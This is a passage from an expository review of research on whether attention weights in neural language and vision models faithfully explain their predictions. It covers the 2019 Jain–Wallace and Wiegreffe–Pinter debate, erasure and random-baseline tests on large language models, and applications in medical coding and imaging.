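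For most other texts, the weights may have mattered so little because of how the LSTM encodes information. If every hidden state encodes that a review is negative, any attention weights will give nearly the same output, even if that information came from the word "waste".

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected instead that a trained model does not assign its weights arbitrarily, because the attention layer learns, together with the rest of the network, to compute them from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights and showed that the final layer would give the same answer with other weights, but they did not show that any trained model would produce those weights. They concede that the alternatives may be unlikely given what the attention layer has learned.

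The search also chose new weights for each text separately. The classifier reduces all of a review's weights to a single number, so Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that a search with this freedom could reproduce that number.

Jain accepted in a blog post that researchers should study the model that produces the weights rather than a single heat map. But he asked why they then present heat maps of a few examples, as Jain and Wiegreffe report. This is a fair criticism of the applied papers, many of which relied on such examples.

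### A trained adversary

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of the original while using different attention weights. The training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the difference between their predictions. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the training rewards that difference. The adversary has to compute weights for every text with the same set of learned parameters, so it has far less freedom than the earlier search.

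The results below are for $\lambda = 0.001$. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | F1 of original | F1 of adversary | Average change in prediction | Average divergence of weights (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
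| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these datasets, but that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy it is. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's search had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary still spread its weight over several words.

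The results support Jain and Wallace more than this conclusion suggests. On IMDB, the adversary's attention weights diverged from the original's almost as much as possible, yet it was as accurate as the original and its predicted probabilities differed by about two percentage points on average. The different weights substantially reduced performance only on the diabetes data, and even there a weaker adversary, with a divergence of 0.409, matched the original's F1 score.

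Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention weights vary without an adversary, by training the ordinary model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes data, they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients were less remarkable than they had seemed.

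This variation also counts against the heat maps. If retraining a model changes the map for the same patient, a doctor should not treat either map as a fact about the patient. Each map could still be faithful to its own model, because two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways. The trained adversary is likewise a different model with different hidden states, so its weights show only that the same predictions do not require the same weights, not that the original's weights are a false account of the original.

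### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Much of the disagreement concerned what the existence of alternative weights implies. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if very different attention weights are compatible with the same prediction, they are an equally plausible explanation, so presenting the original weights as the reason for the prediction is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". A model may be able to reach the same prediction in several ways, but it still computes one particular set of weights. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) summarise the point by saying that several plausible explanations can be similarly faithful.

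The reply works well for texts that contain several good reasons for a classification, since a heat map that highlights only one of them is incomplete but may still be right. It works less well for the review in which the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", because "was" is not a plausible second reason to classify the review as negative. The hidden state at "was" probably carries information from other words, and the one at "waste" may too. According to Jain and Wiegreffe, Jain agreed in his blog post that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. The weights alone cannot show this, but deleting words from the input could.

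### Removing the highest weights

Working independently of Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They examined only whether an attention weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it applies to, not the importance of the original word. Overwriting the attention weights of a trained model is a sound test of this narrower claim.

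Serrano and Smith used topic labels from Yahoo Answers and ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten classes. Some of their models put attention over all the words of a document. Others were hierarchical attention networks, for which they tested only the sentence weights. They built each design with a recurrent network, with a convolutional network that looks only at nearby positions, and with neither, for a total of 24 models.

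"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) first tested the largest attention weight by setting it to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1, and rerunning the final layer, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Removing the largest weight usually had the greater effect, and in most of the exceptions the two weights had been nearly equal. But in the hierarchical recurrent models, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class for only 9 to 14 percent of documents. One reason may be that documents contain repeated information. If several sentences in a question mention sport, the model can still assign the right topic without one of them.

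Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with three others:

- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, from highest to lowest
- that gradient multiplied by the weight

Attention often did better than the random order but worse than the two gradient rankings. In 10 of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional network, the plain gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half the documents. In all 16, this happened at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

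Part of this advantage probably comes from the gradient's sign. A gradient is positive if increasing the weight would make the predicted class more likely, so the gradient ranking removes supporting evidence first. The attention ranking also removes heavily weighted evidence against the prediction, which makes the model more confident and delays the change in its prediction. Serrano and Smith note that a looser definition of importance would count influence on any class. Attention might do better by that definition, but someone who wants to know why a model chose a class needs the stricter one.

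Attention also did better at the top of the ranking than the overall result suggests. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the single position with the largest attention weight changed the prediction more often than removing the position that gradients ranked highest. The advantage of gradients came from documents where several positions had to be removed to change the prediction. This matters for heat maps, because readers mostly look at the darkest word.

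In recurrent models with attention over all the words, changing the predicted class often required removing a large fraction of the hundreds of positions. Even a perfect ranking would then be of little use as an explanation, because no one can consider hundreds of words at once. The convolutional models required far fewer removals, and the models with neither a recurrent nor a convolutional network required fewer still. This supports the idea that recurrent networks spread the evidence over many hidden states.

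In the models with neither network, attention weights indicated importance about as well as gradients or better. But these models were less accurate. When attention covered all the words, leaving out the recurrent network lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and "by no means a fail-safe" one.

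### Datasets that did not need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the classifiers benefited from attention. They retrained the LSTM with equal attention weights across each text, so that the final layer received a plain average of the hidden states. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They concluded that neither dataset was a useful test case, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both. They kept SST, a borderline case where the score fell from 0.831 to 0.822. The falls were larger on IMDB (0.023), anaemia (0.039) and diabetes (0.069).

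This objection removes Jain and Wallace's most extreme correlations from the evidence, the values of 0.08 to 0.13 on 20 Newsgroups, but leaves the modest ones for film reviews and hospital records. It is also a concern for users of heat maps. A heat map from a model trained on AG News looks like any other, so users cannot tell from it that equal weights would have worked just as well.

A task may not need attention even though a particular trained model relies on it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, separated the two cases. They imposed equal weights either throughout training and use, or only when using a model that had trained with ordinary attention. They also shuffled the weights of trained models. The table shows the resulting changes, in percentage points of accuracy or, for translation, in BLEU:

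| Dataset | Score with attention | Equal weights in training and use | Equal weights in use only | Shuffled weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (English–German translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

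A network can learn to classify IMDB reviews almost as well without attention, but a network trained with attention loses five or six points when its attention weights are changed. On AG News, even the network trained with attention hardly used those weights.

### Single texts, paired texts and translation

Because the losses were much larger in the lower half of the table, Vashishth and colleagues argued that the dispute was partly about the choice of task. In a classifier with one input text, a position's attention score depends only on the hidden state there and on learned numbers that are the same for every text. They showed that an attention layer of this kind has nearly the same form as a gate, a standard component that scales each signal up or down according to the signal itself. On SNLI, the score also depends on the second sentence, and in translation it also depends on the words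 written so far. They concluded that attention weights reflect the model's reasoning in those tasks but not in the classification of single texts.

In the basic model for SNLI, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, so the second sentence can influence the answer only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the classifier has no information about the second sentence, and its accuracy drops to about 34 percent, roughly what guessing among three classes would achieve. The model therefore needs its attention weights, but this does not show that the words with the largest weights are the reasons for its answer.

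The gate argument also does not show that weights are uninformative for single texts, since a gate controls how much each hidden state contributes. It does not fit Jain and Wallace's rank correlations either. Of their paired-text datasets, SNLI had correlations about the same as those for film reviews, and CNN had lower ones.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. For each of IMDB and bAbI, they used 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. With the original weights, the annotators found the words relevant in 84 percent of the film reviews and 98.5 percent of the bAbI puzzles. After shuffling, the model still classified 84 percent of the reviews correctly but solved only 24 percent of the puzzles. The annotators thus found the original weights plausible in both tasks, but again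 only the puzzle model depended on them.

### Clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the earlier experiments on notes from intensive care and on the records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery at Massachusetts General Hospital. The notes averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 words per patient.

Attention clearly improved the LSTM on these tasks, which weakens the objection that the model did not need it. The table gives the AUC for each model. The last column shows the LSTM's AUC after Jain and colleagues replaced its trained attention weights with weights from another source, described below.

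| Prediction | Logistic regression | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | LSTM with replaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Complications after knee surgery | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Complications after hip surgery | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

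The attention model did much better than the LSTM without attention, but logistic regression on a bag of words did just as well. A hospital that chose the attention model for both accuracy and an explanation would have gained almost no accuracy over logistic regression, which has one readable coefficient per word.

The attention weights had Kendall correlations of 0.24 to 0.49 with gradients, similar to those in the first paper. Shuffling the weights or searching for alternatives left the predictions unchanged in a large majority of cases. These two experiments again overwrote the weights of a trained model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to them.

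Jain and colleagues computed the replacement weights by applying softmax to the absolute values of the logistic regression's word coefficients. A word therefore had the same score in every patient's record. The resulting weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, but the AUC fell by no more than 0.05 and rose for knee surgery. When they trained the LSTM with these weights from the start, it performed about as well as with ordinary attention. The exact weights that an LSTM learns are therefore not essential to its accuracy, even on tasks where attention helps a great deal.

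### Testing the weights in a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred weights in the other direction, from the LSTM to a simpler model. They built a small network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and forced it to combine the words using weights they supplied. If the LSTM's weights identified informative words, they should help this network too. The F1 scores were:

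| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's attention weights worked better than those the simple network learned on all four datasets. This is good evidence against the idea that attention weights are arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to show that the weights capture some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on a particular model.

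For that reason, the test cannot show that the weights are faithful to the LSTM. They may point to words that are informative in general while the LSTM bases a particular prediction on something else. The LSTM also computes its weights after reading the whole text. If it has classified a review with "great cast" and "dull plot" as negative, it could put most of the weight on "dull", and the choice of word would then pass its prediction to the simple network.

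The adversary's weights were poor guides except on the anaemia data. There they were closer to the original weights, and according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, a handful of words indicate the diagnosis. They concluded that the adversary's weights are not an equally good alternative to the original ones. But the IMDB result also supports their opponents. The adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, while the simple network scored 0.700 with the adversary's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. An LSTM can therefore classify reviews accurately while its attention weights direct a reader away from the informative words.

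### Common ground and two definitions

By the end of 2019, the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations and confirmed that a trained model can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. They wrote that this "should provide pause" to anyone looking to attention for one true, faithful account of a model. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement in models without a recurrent network, and granted that other designs might behave differently. Whether attention weights explain a model's predictions depends on the model and the dataset, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, advised researchers to test their own case.

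Jain and Wallace assumed that an explanation must be faithful, and Jain later acknowledged in his blog post that they had not made this clear enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter also allowed for explanations that are only plausible. The right way to test those is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. But for faithful explanations, Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the uniqueness requirement is well defined. If a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, they wrote, analysing its attention does not reveal how it gets from input to output.

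## Tests on transformers and large language models

The 2019 dispute concerned small classifiers with a single attention layer, whereas today's language models are transformers with dozens. To find out whether the same results hold for transformers, researchers must tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones without knowing how much each word actually mattered to a prediction. Some studies therefore compare explanation methods with one another. Most others remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

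### Methods that disagree

Jain and Wallace counted it against attention that its rankings agreed poorly with gradients. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, asked how well the other methods agree among themselves. They explained 500 predictions from each of five datasets with LIME, two refined gradient methods (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) and two versions of SHAP. One model was the LSTM design that Jain and Wallace had used, and the other was DistilBERT. For attention, they took the raw weights of the LSTM and attention rollout for the transformer. The table shows the mean Kendall's τ:

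| Model | Other methods with one another | Other methods with attention |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On the LSTM, the other methods agreed with attention less than they agreed with one another, as in 2019. They agreed with attention slightly more than with one another on DistilBERT. If disagreement is a sign of failure, at most one of these methods works on DistilBERT, and the results don't show which.

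Neely and colleagues reject agreement between rankings as a standard. They argue that a ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no right answer about which word matters more. A low correlation between two rankings therefore shows only that they differ. This removes one argument against attention in transformers, but it gives no reason to trust attention as an explanation.

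The same study compared DistilBERT with a version that had equal attention weights. The equal-weight version's accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points lower on IMDB and 1.9 points lower on SST, but 10 points lower on SNLI and 18 points lower on MultiNLI, a larger dataset of sentence pairs. Even a transformer can therefore classify film reviews almost as accurately when it weights all words equally.

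### Removing words creates unfamiliar inputs

Erasure tests come in two main forms. A sufficiency test keeps only the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model still makes the same prediction. A comprehensiveness test removes those words and checks whether its confidence in that prediction falls. Both give the model texts full of gaps or placeholders, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs because they are unlike anything in its training data.

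*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. The importance of every word then depends on the model's output for the mask token alone, but the training data contained no label for that token. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 95 percent probability of being positive. If it happens to give the mask token 90 percent, "superb" seems to contribute 5 percentage points. If another training run produces 30 percent for the mask token, the same word seems to contribute 65.

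Hase and colleagues accept that removing the word changed that model's output. But they argue that an importance score may partly reflect the random numbers that training started from, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

They also removed the same randomly chosen words in five ways and measured the model's accuracy after each. With BERT on SST, replacing words with zero vectors led to accuracy up to 10 points lower than replacing them with the mask token. The two best methods were using the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed words.

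Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on texts with most of the words removed as well as on complete texts. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, they also tried many random sets of words for each text and kept the one with the best comprehensiveness score. The average best score was 55.8 with ordinary training and 31.6 with the modified training, so the model's unfamiliarity with incomplete texts had probably inflated the first figure. But an auditor can't use this remedy on a system already in service, because retraining produces a different model.

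The problem affects most erasure tests of attention, although Hase and colleagues did not test attention weights themselves. It may have affected Serrano and Smith's original erasure experiments, since zeroing attention weights can give the final layer weighted sums unlike those in training.

### Highlighted words that count against the prediction

An attention weight has no sign, and Liu and colleagues measured how often this misleads. For each prediction, they removed the input with the largest score and checked whether the model became less confident, averaging the results over three ways of removing it. If the score was positive but confidence rose, they counted an error. They also tried multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, or by only the gradient's sign or size. These are the shares of predictions with an error:

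| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

For about three in ten texts, the darkest word on a heat map of attention weights would be one whose removal made the model more confident. Multiplying the weights by the gradient almost eliminated this problem. Multiplying by the gradient's size alone reduced the errors at least as much as multiplying by its sign alone, even though the size adds no sign to the score. Part of the improvement must therefore come from selecting a different word, presumably one with a larger effect on the output.

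The usual erasure scores were nearly the same whether or not an explanation ranked a wrong word at the top, because these scores average over many words.

The text classifiers in this study were recurrent or convolutional networks. The only transformers were two models that answer questions about images. Methods that worked well on the simpler networks often made more errors on these two models. Adding layers to the text classifiers also increased the errors of almost every method. The low error rates in the last row may therefore be too optimistic for a model with dozens of layers.

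### A comparison with random words

A high erasure score means little if removing any other words would have produced the same score. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore test whether the words an explanation picks do better than random ones. Their procedure, Intervention-Consistent Explanation, works as follows:

1. Take the 20 percent of tokens that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Keep these and remove the rest, either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. A blacklist excludes replacement tokens that give away the answer.
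3. Calculate how much of the prediction survives.
4. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats.

The measure in step 3 is

$$R = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction, given the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text.

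In one example, a model gives the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, so $R$ is 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79. The two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92 percent. With the same model and explanation, replacing the other words instead of deleting them gives "gorgeous a seductive an". The score is then 0.61, $R$ is 0.39 and the win rate is 68 percent.

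Random explanations would have a win rate of about 50 percent. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence and call an explanation faithful if its rate is above 60 percent. This standard is lenient because, at 60 percent, two in five random sets do at least as well as the explanation.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. One of these, e-SNLI, consists of SNLI sentence pairs with human rationales. For attention, they averaged the weights over all layers and heads. The first number in each cell is the win rate of attention under deletion, and the second is the win rate under replacement:

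| Model | SST | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
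| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The win rate varies widely by model. On IMDB under deletion, it ranges from 44.0 percent for GPT-2, where the fifth of a review that attention highlights does worse than most random fifths, to 94.9 percent for Qwen 2.5, where it does better than nearly all of them.

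The method of removal can matter just as much. On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 has a win rate of 86.4 percent under deletion but 42.6 percent under replacement. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, 15 are above the 55 percent line under both methods and 8 are below it under both. In the other 5, switching from deletion to replacement moves the result across the line: four fall below it and one (Llama 3.1 on IMDB) rises above it. Qwen 2.5 is the only model above the line on all four datasets under both methods.

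Neither deletion nor replacement is the correct way to remove words. Deleting four fifths of a long review leaves fragments, which may be why replacement gives the higher win rate on IMDB for four of the seven models. But replacement tokens can add signals of their own. Basu and Chakraborty also tried a third method, replacing words with an unknown-word token, on 100 SST examples. Attention in GPT-2 then had a win rate of 12.9 percent, compared with 59.8 percent under deletion. They did not use this method in the main tests because it makes models like GPT-2 produce degenerate output.

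### Attention against gradients in the same test

Serrano and Smith found that gradients usually ranked importance better than attention, but Basu and Chakraborty found the opposite on short texts. In the deletion test on SST, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models, with the largest gap in DeepSeek (62.2 against 40.5 percent). Across all four datasets, gradients did worse than random words in 14 of 28 deletion cases, while attention did worse in only 4. In some reviews, gradients gave the highest score to the word "a" and ignored the adjectives.

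Attention is therefore the better choice of the two for many short texts, but it may still be a poor one. In three of the seven models, its win rate on SST was at most 53.2 percent. The advantage also does not hold for every transformer. In a separate test of BERT on IMDB reviews, the words picked by gradients were significantly better than random ones in 57 percent of the examples, compared with 33 percent for attention. On SST, neither method was significantly better than random in any example.

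Prompt wording affected the results too. For GPT-2 on SST, attention's win rate was 72.7 percent with one instruction and 43.4 percent with a shorter one. GPT-2 classified only 52 and 59 percent of the sentences correctly with these prompts, so many of the explanations are for predictions little better than guessing, which would get about half right.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared the highlighted tokens with the human rationales in e-SNLI. In the three models they checked, the overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate on the faithfulness test (absolute value below 0.04).

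### Explanations of generated text

These tests concern classification, but people mostly use language models to write. When a model writes several sentences, a fact in the prompt can influence the last sentence directly or through the sentences before it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested explanations of this influence on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They added up the attention weights over all layers and heads and multiplied them by Integrated Gradients, so they did not test attention alone.

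Their erasure test blanks out the sentences of the prompt one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how quickly the original output becomes unlikely. A lower score is better. These are some results for questions that require several steps of reasoning over a long text:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.474 | 0.395 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.470 | 0.383 |
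| Filling gaps with plausible words | 0.358 | 0.307 |
| Blanking one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.305 |

Adding attention to gradients hardly improved on gradients alone. On another task, listing facts from the prompt, it worsened Qwen 3 8B's score from 0.210 to 0.235. The last method in the table has an advantage because it blanks sentences the same way the test does. The method that fills the gaps with plausible words lacks this advantage but still did much better than gradients combined with attention.

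Walker and Ewetz then traced influence through the sentences the model had already written, which an attention map connecting only the prompt to the final answer leaves out. This improved the attention-based explanations in every erasure test. For Llama 3 8B, for example, it lowered the score from 0.470 to 0.418 in the table above.

### Does behaviour follow attention?

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention weights in language models of 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Before the softmax in every layer and head, they added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers believe help a model keep track of earlier text. If attention to these tokens drives the model's use of context, its predictions should improve.

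With the largest constant, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, but predictions mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. The larger Llama model got worse, but this result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is largely descriptive, and that these tokens matter because of what the model has computed at their positions. In an experiment consistent with this view, inserting commas at clause boundaries disturbed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting random words did, and improved the larger Llama model's predictions. However, the random words were also inserted in random places, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the comma from the effect of its position.

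The attention experiment also provides limited evidence. In the smaller Llama model, the average weight rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139, a small absolute change. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, but many of their predictions depended on text much further back. They also tested a whole class of tokens at once, so the result does not show whether the most heavily weighted word in a particular text influenced the output.

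Their other argument does not fit their own figures. They gave each model four facts about invented names and checked whether it ranked the right name above the other three. They then compared the results with how quickly attention declines with distance:

| Model | Decline in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 58.5% |
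| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

Of the three models, the one that kept the most attention at a distance did best, and the one that kept the least did worst. This contradicts Dangal and Shakya's statement that the difference between Llama and OPT is the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict. The results are not evidence against a causal link, but they cannot establish one because the models differ in many other ways.

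### Medical codes

Attention-based explanations remained standard in automated medical coding after CAML. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (2024), Edin, Borgholt and colleagues found that most studies in this field had used attention weights without comparing them with any other method, and that none had tested faithfulness. The team tested attention, rollout, gradients, LIME, SHAP and the removal of single tokens on a transformer that assigns codes to hospital discharge summaries.

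They noticed that attention and gradients were both often unreliable but rarely failed in the same places. Their new method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two:

$$\text{score}_{j,n} = \alpha_{j,n} \left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert$$

Here $\alpha_{j,n}$ is the attention weight of token $n$ for code $j$, $x_n$ is the token's vector and $f_j$ is the model's output for the code. Suppose a full stop has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient score of 0.02, while "hypertension" has 0.2 and 0.3. Attention alone would rank the full stop first, but AttInGrad multiplies the two scores, which gives 0.01 and 0.06, so it ranks "hypertension" first.

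Edin and colleagues report that AttInGrad was substantially more faithful and more plausible than earlier methods, including attention alone. Attention was therefore useful as part of an explanation. But like the norm-based measure, AttInGrad cannot show that a passage counted against assigning a code.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) used the same models and method to measure how often the highlighted text matches the evidence that professional coders had marked. The best model, which had been trained on such evidence, highlighted at least one of the right tokens in about 80 percent of cases, though exact matches were much less common. In 46 percent of the complete misses, the highlighted text still had the same meaning as the coders' evidence. Because the coders had marked only enough text to justify each code, a second mention of the same illness could count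 as a miss. These figures measure plausibility, but they suggest that such highlights could help a coder find the relevant passage faster.

### Medical images

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat them like words. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) had medical experts draw boxes around the signs of disease in 50 images from each of four datasets. The study then compared the boxes with three kinds of map: attention in the last layer, Grad-CAM, and the relevance method from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

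They trained four versions of the model on each dataset. In 14 of the 16 cases, the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the box more often than that of the Grad-CAM map. The relevance method was better at covering the whole box. Its maps overlapped with the boxes more than the attention maps did in all 12 cases where the model had been pretrained on other images. For breast tumours, however, no method had an average overlap above 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match.

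Pretraining changed the attention maps even when it hardly changed the accuracy. Two models for detecting colon polyps that differed in pretraining were both right more than 99.5 percent of the time, but the brightest point of the attention map was inside the box marking the polyp in 36 percent of images for one model and 96 percent for the other.

The boxes show where the disease is, but the model may have relied on other parts of the image. If a model identified sick patients from a scanner mark in a corner, a faithful map would highlight the corner and score zero. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with expert annotations can therefore favour the wrong method.

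*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) rated Grad-CAM more favourably. On images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans, Grad-CAM produced more precise maps than a version of attention rollout that includes gradients, and combining it with a particular pretrained model gave the most faithful explanations. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different images, models and forms of attention, but a hospital that read only one of them might choose the method that performed worse in the other.

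### Choosing a method for a particular model

A result for one model, task and test may not hold for others. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, Mistral had win rates of 83.8 and 89.8 percent on long film reviews, but 51.7 and 42.7 percent on news topics. A developer could have justified using its attention maps for the reviews, but would have had no good reason to trust them for the news topics.

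Developers should run the test on the model, data and prompt that the explanation is for. Basu and Chakraborty's runs took about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one high-end consumer graphics card. They recommend using at least two methods of removing words and comparing the results with those from removing random words. If the two methods disagree, a developer should treat the explanation as uncertain rather than choose the better score. It also makes sense to remove only the top-ranked word, as Liu and colleagues did, to see whether it supported the prediction.

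The comparison with random words also works for a single text, such as the film review, so a lender could use it to check the explanation of one refusal. Even a win rate of 95 percent would not be enough for an auditor, because a word outside the highlighted fifth, such as "she", could still have changed the decision.

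## How people read attention heat maps

In some studies of heat maps, people judge whether a map looks like a sensible explanation, or researchers compare the attention weights with the words that people mark or look at themselves. In others, people do a task, such as predicting whether a model will be right, and researchers measure whether the map helps. Only the task studies can show that a heat map is useful, and no study of readers can show by itself that the map is faithful.

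### Maps that look sensible

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) collected about 700 judgements from crowd workers. Their model, an LSTM with an attention layer, predicts how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the human rationale is "respect". They trained one version as usual and another with a penalty that pushed the attention weights towards the words annotators had marked.

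Workers saw both versions' maps for the same sentence. They found the ordinary version's map sensible 87.9 percent of the time and the rationale-trained version's map 93.3 percent. They preferred the rationale-trained version's map in 34.7 percent of comparisons and the ordinary version's in 18.0 percent. The rest were ties.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the rationale-trained weights were faithful. They masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence, then checked where that word ranked by attention weight. On average it ranked about seventeenth, and the words above it held 69 percent of the weight. A reader who looked at the five darkest words would usually have missed it.

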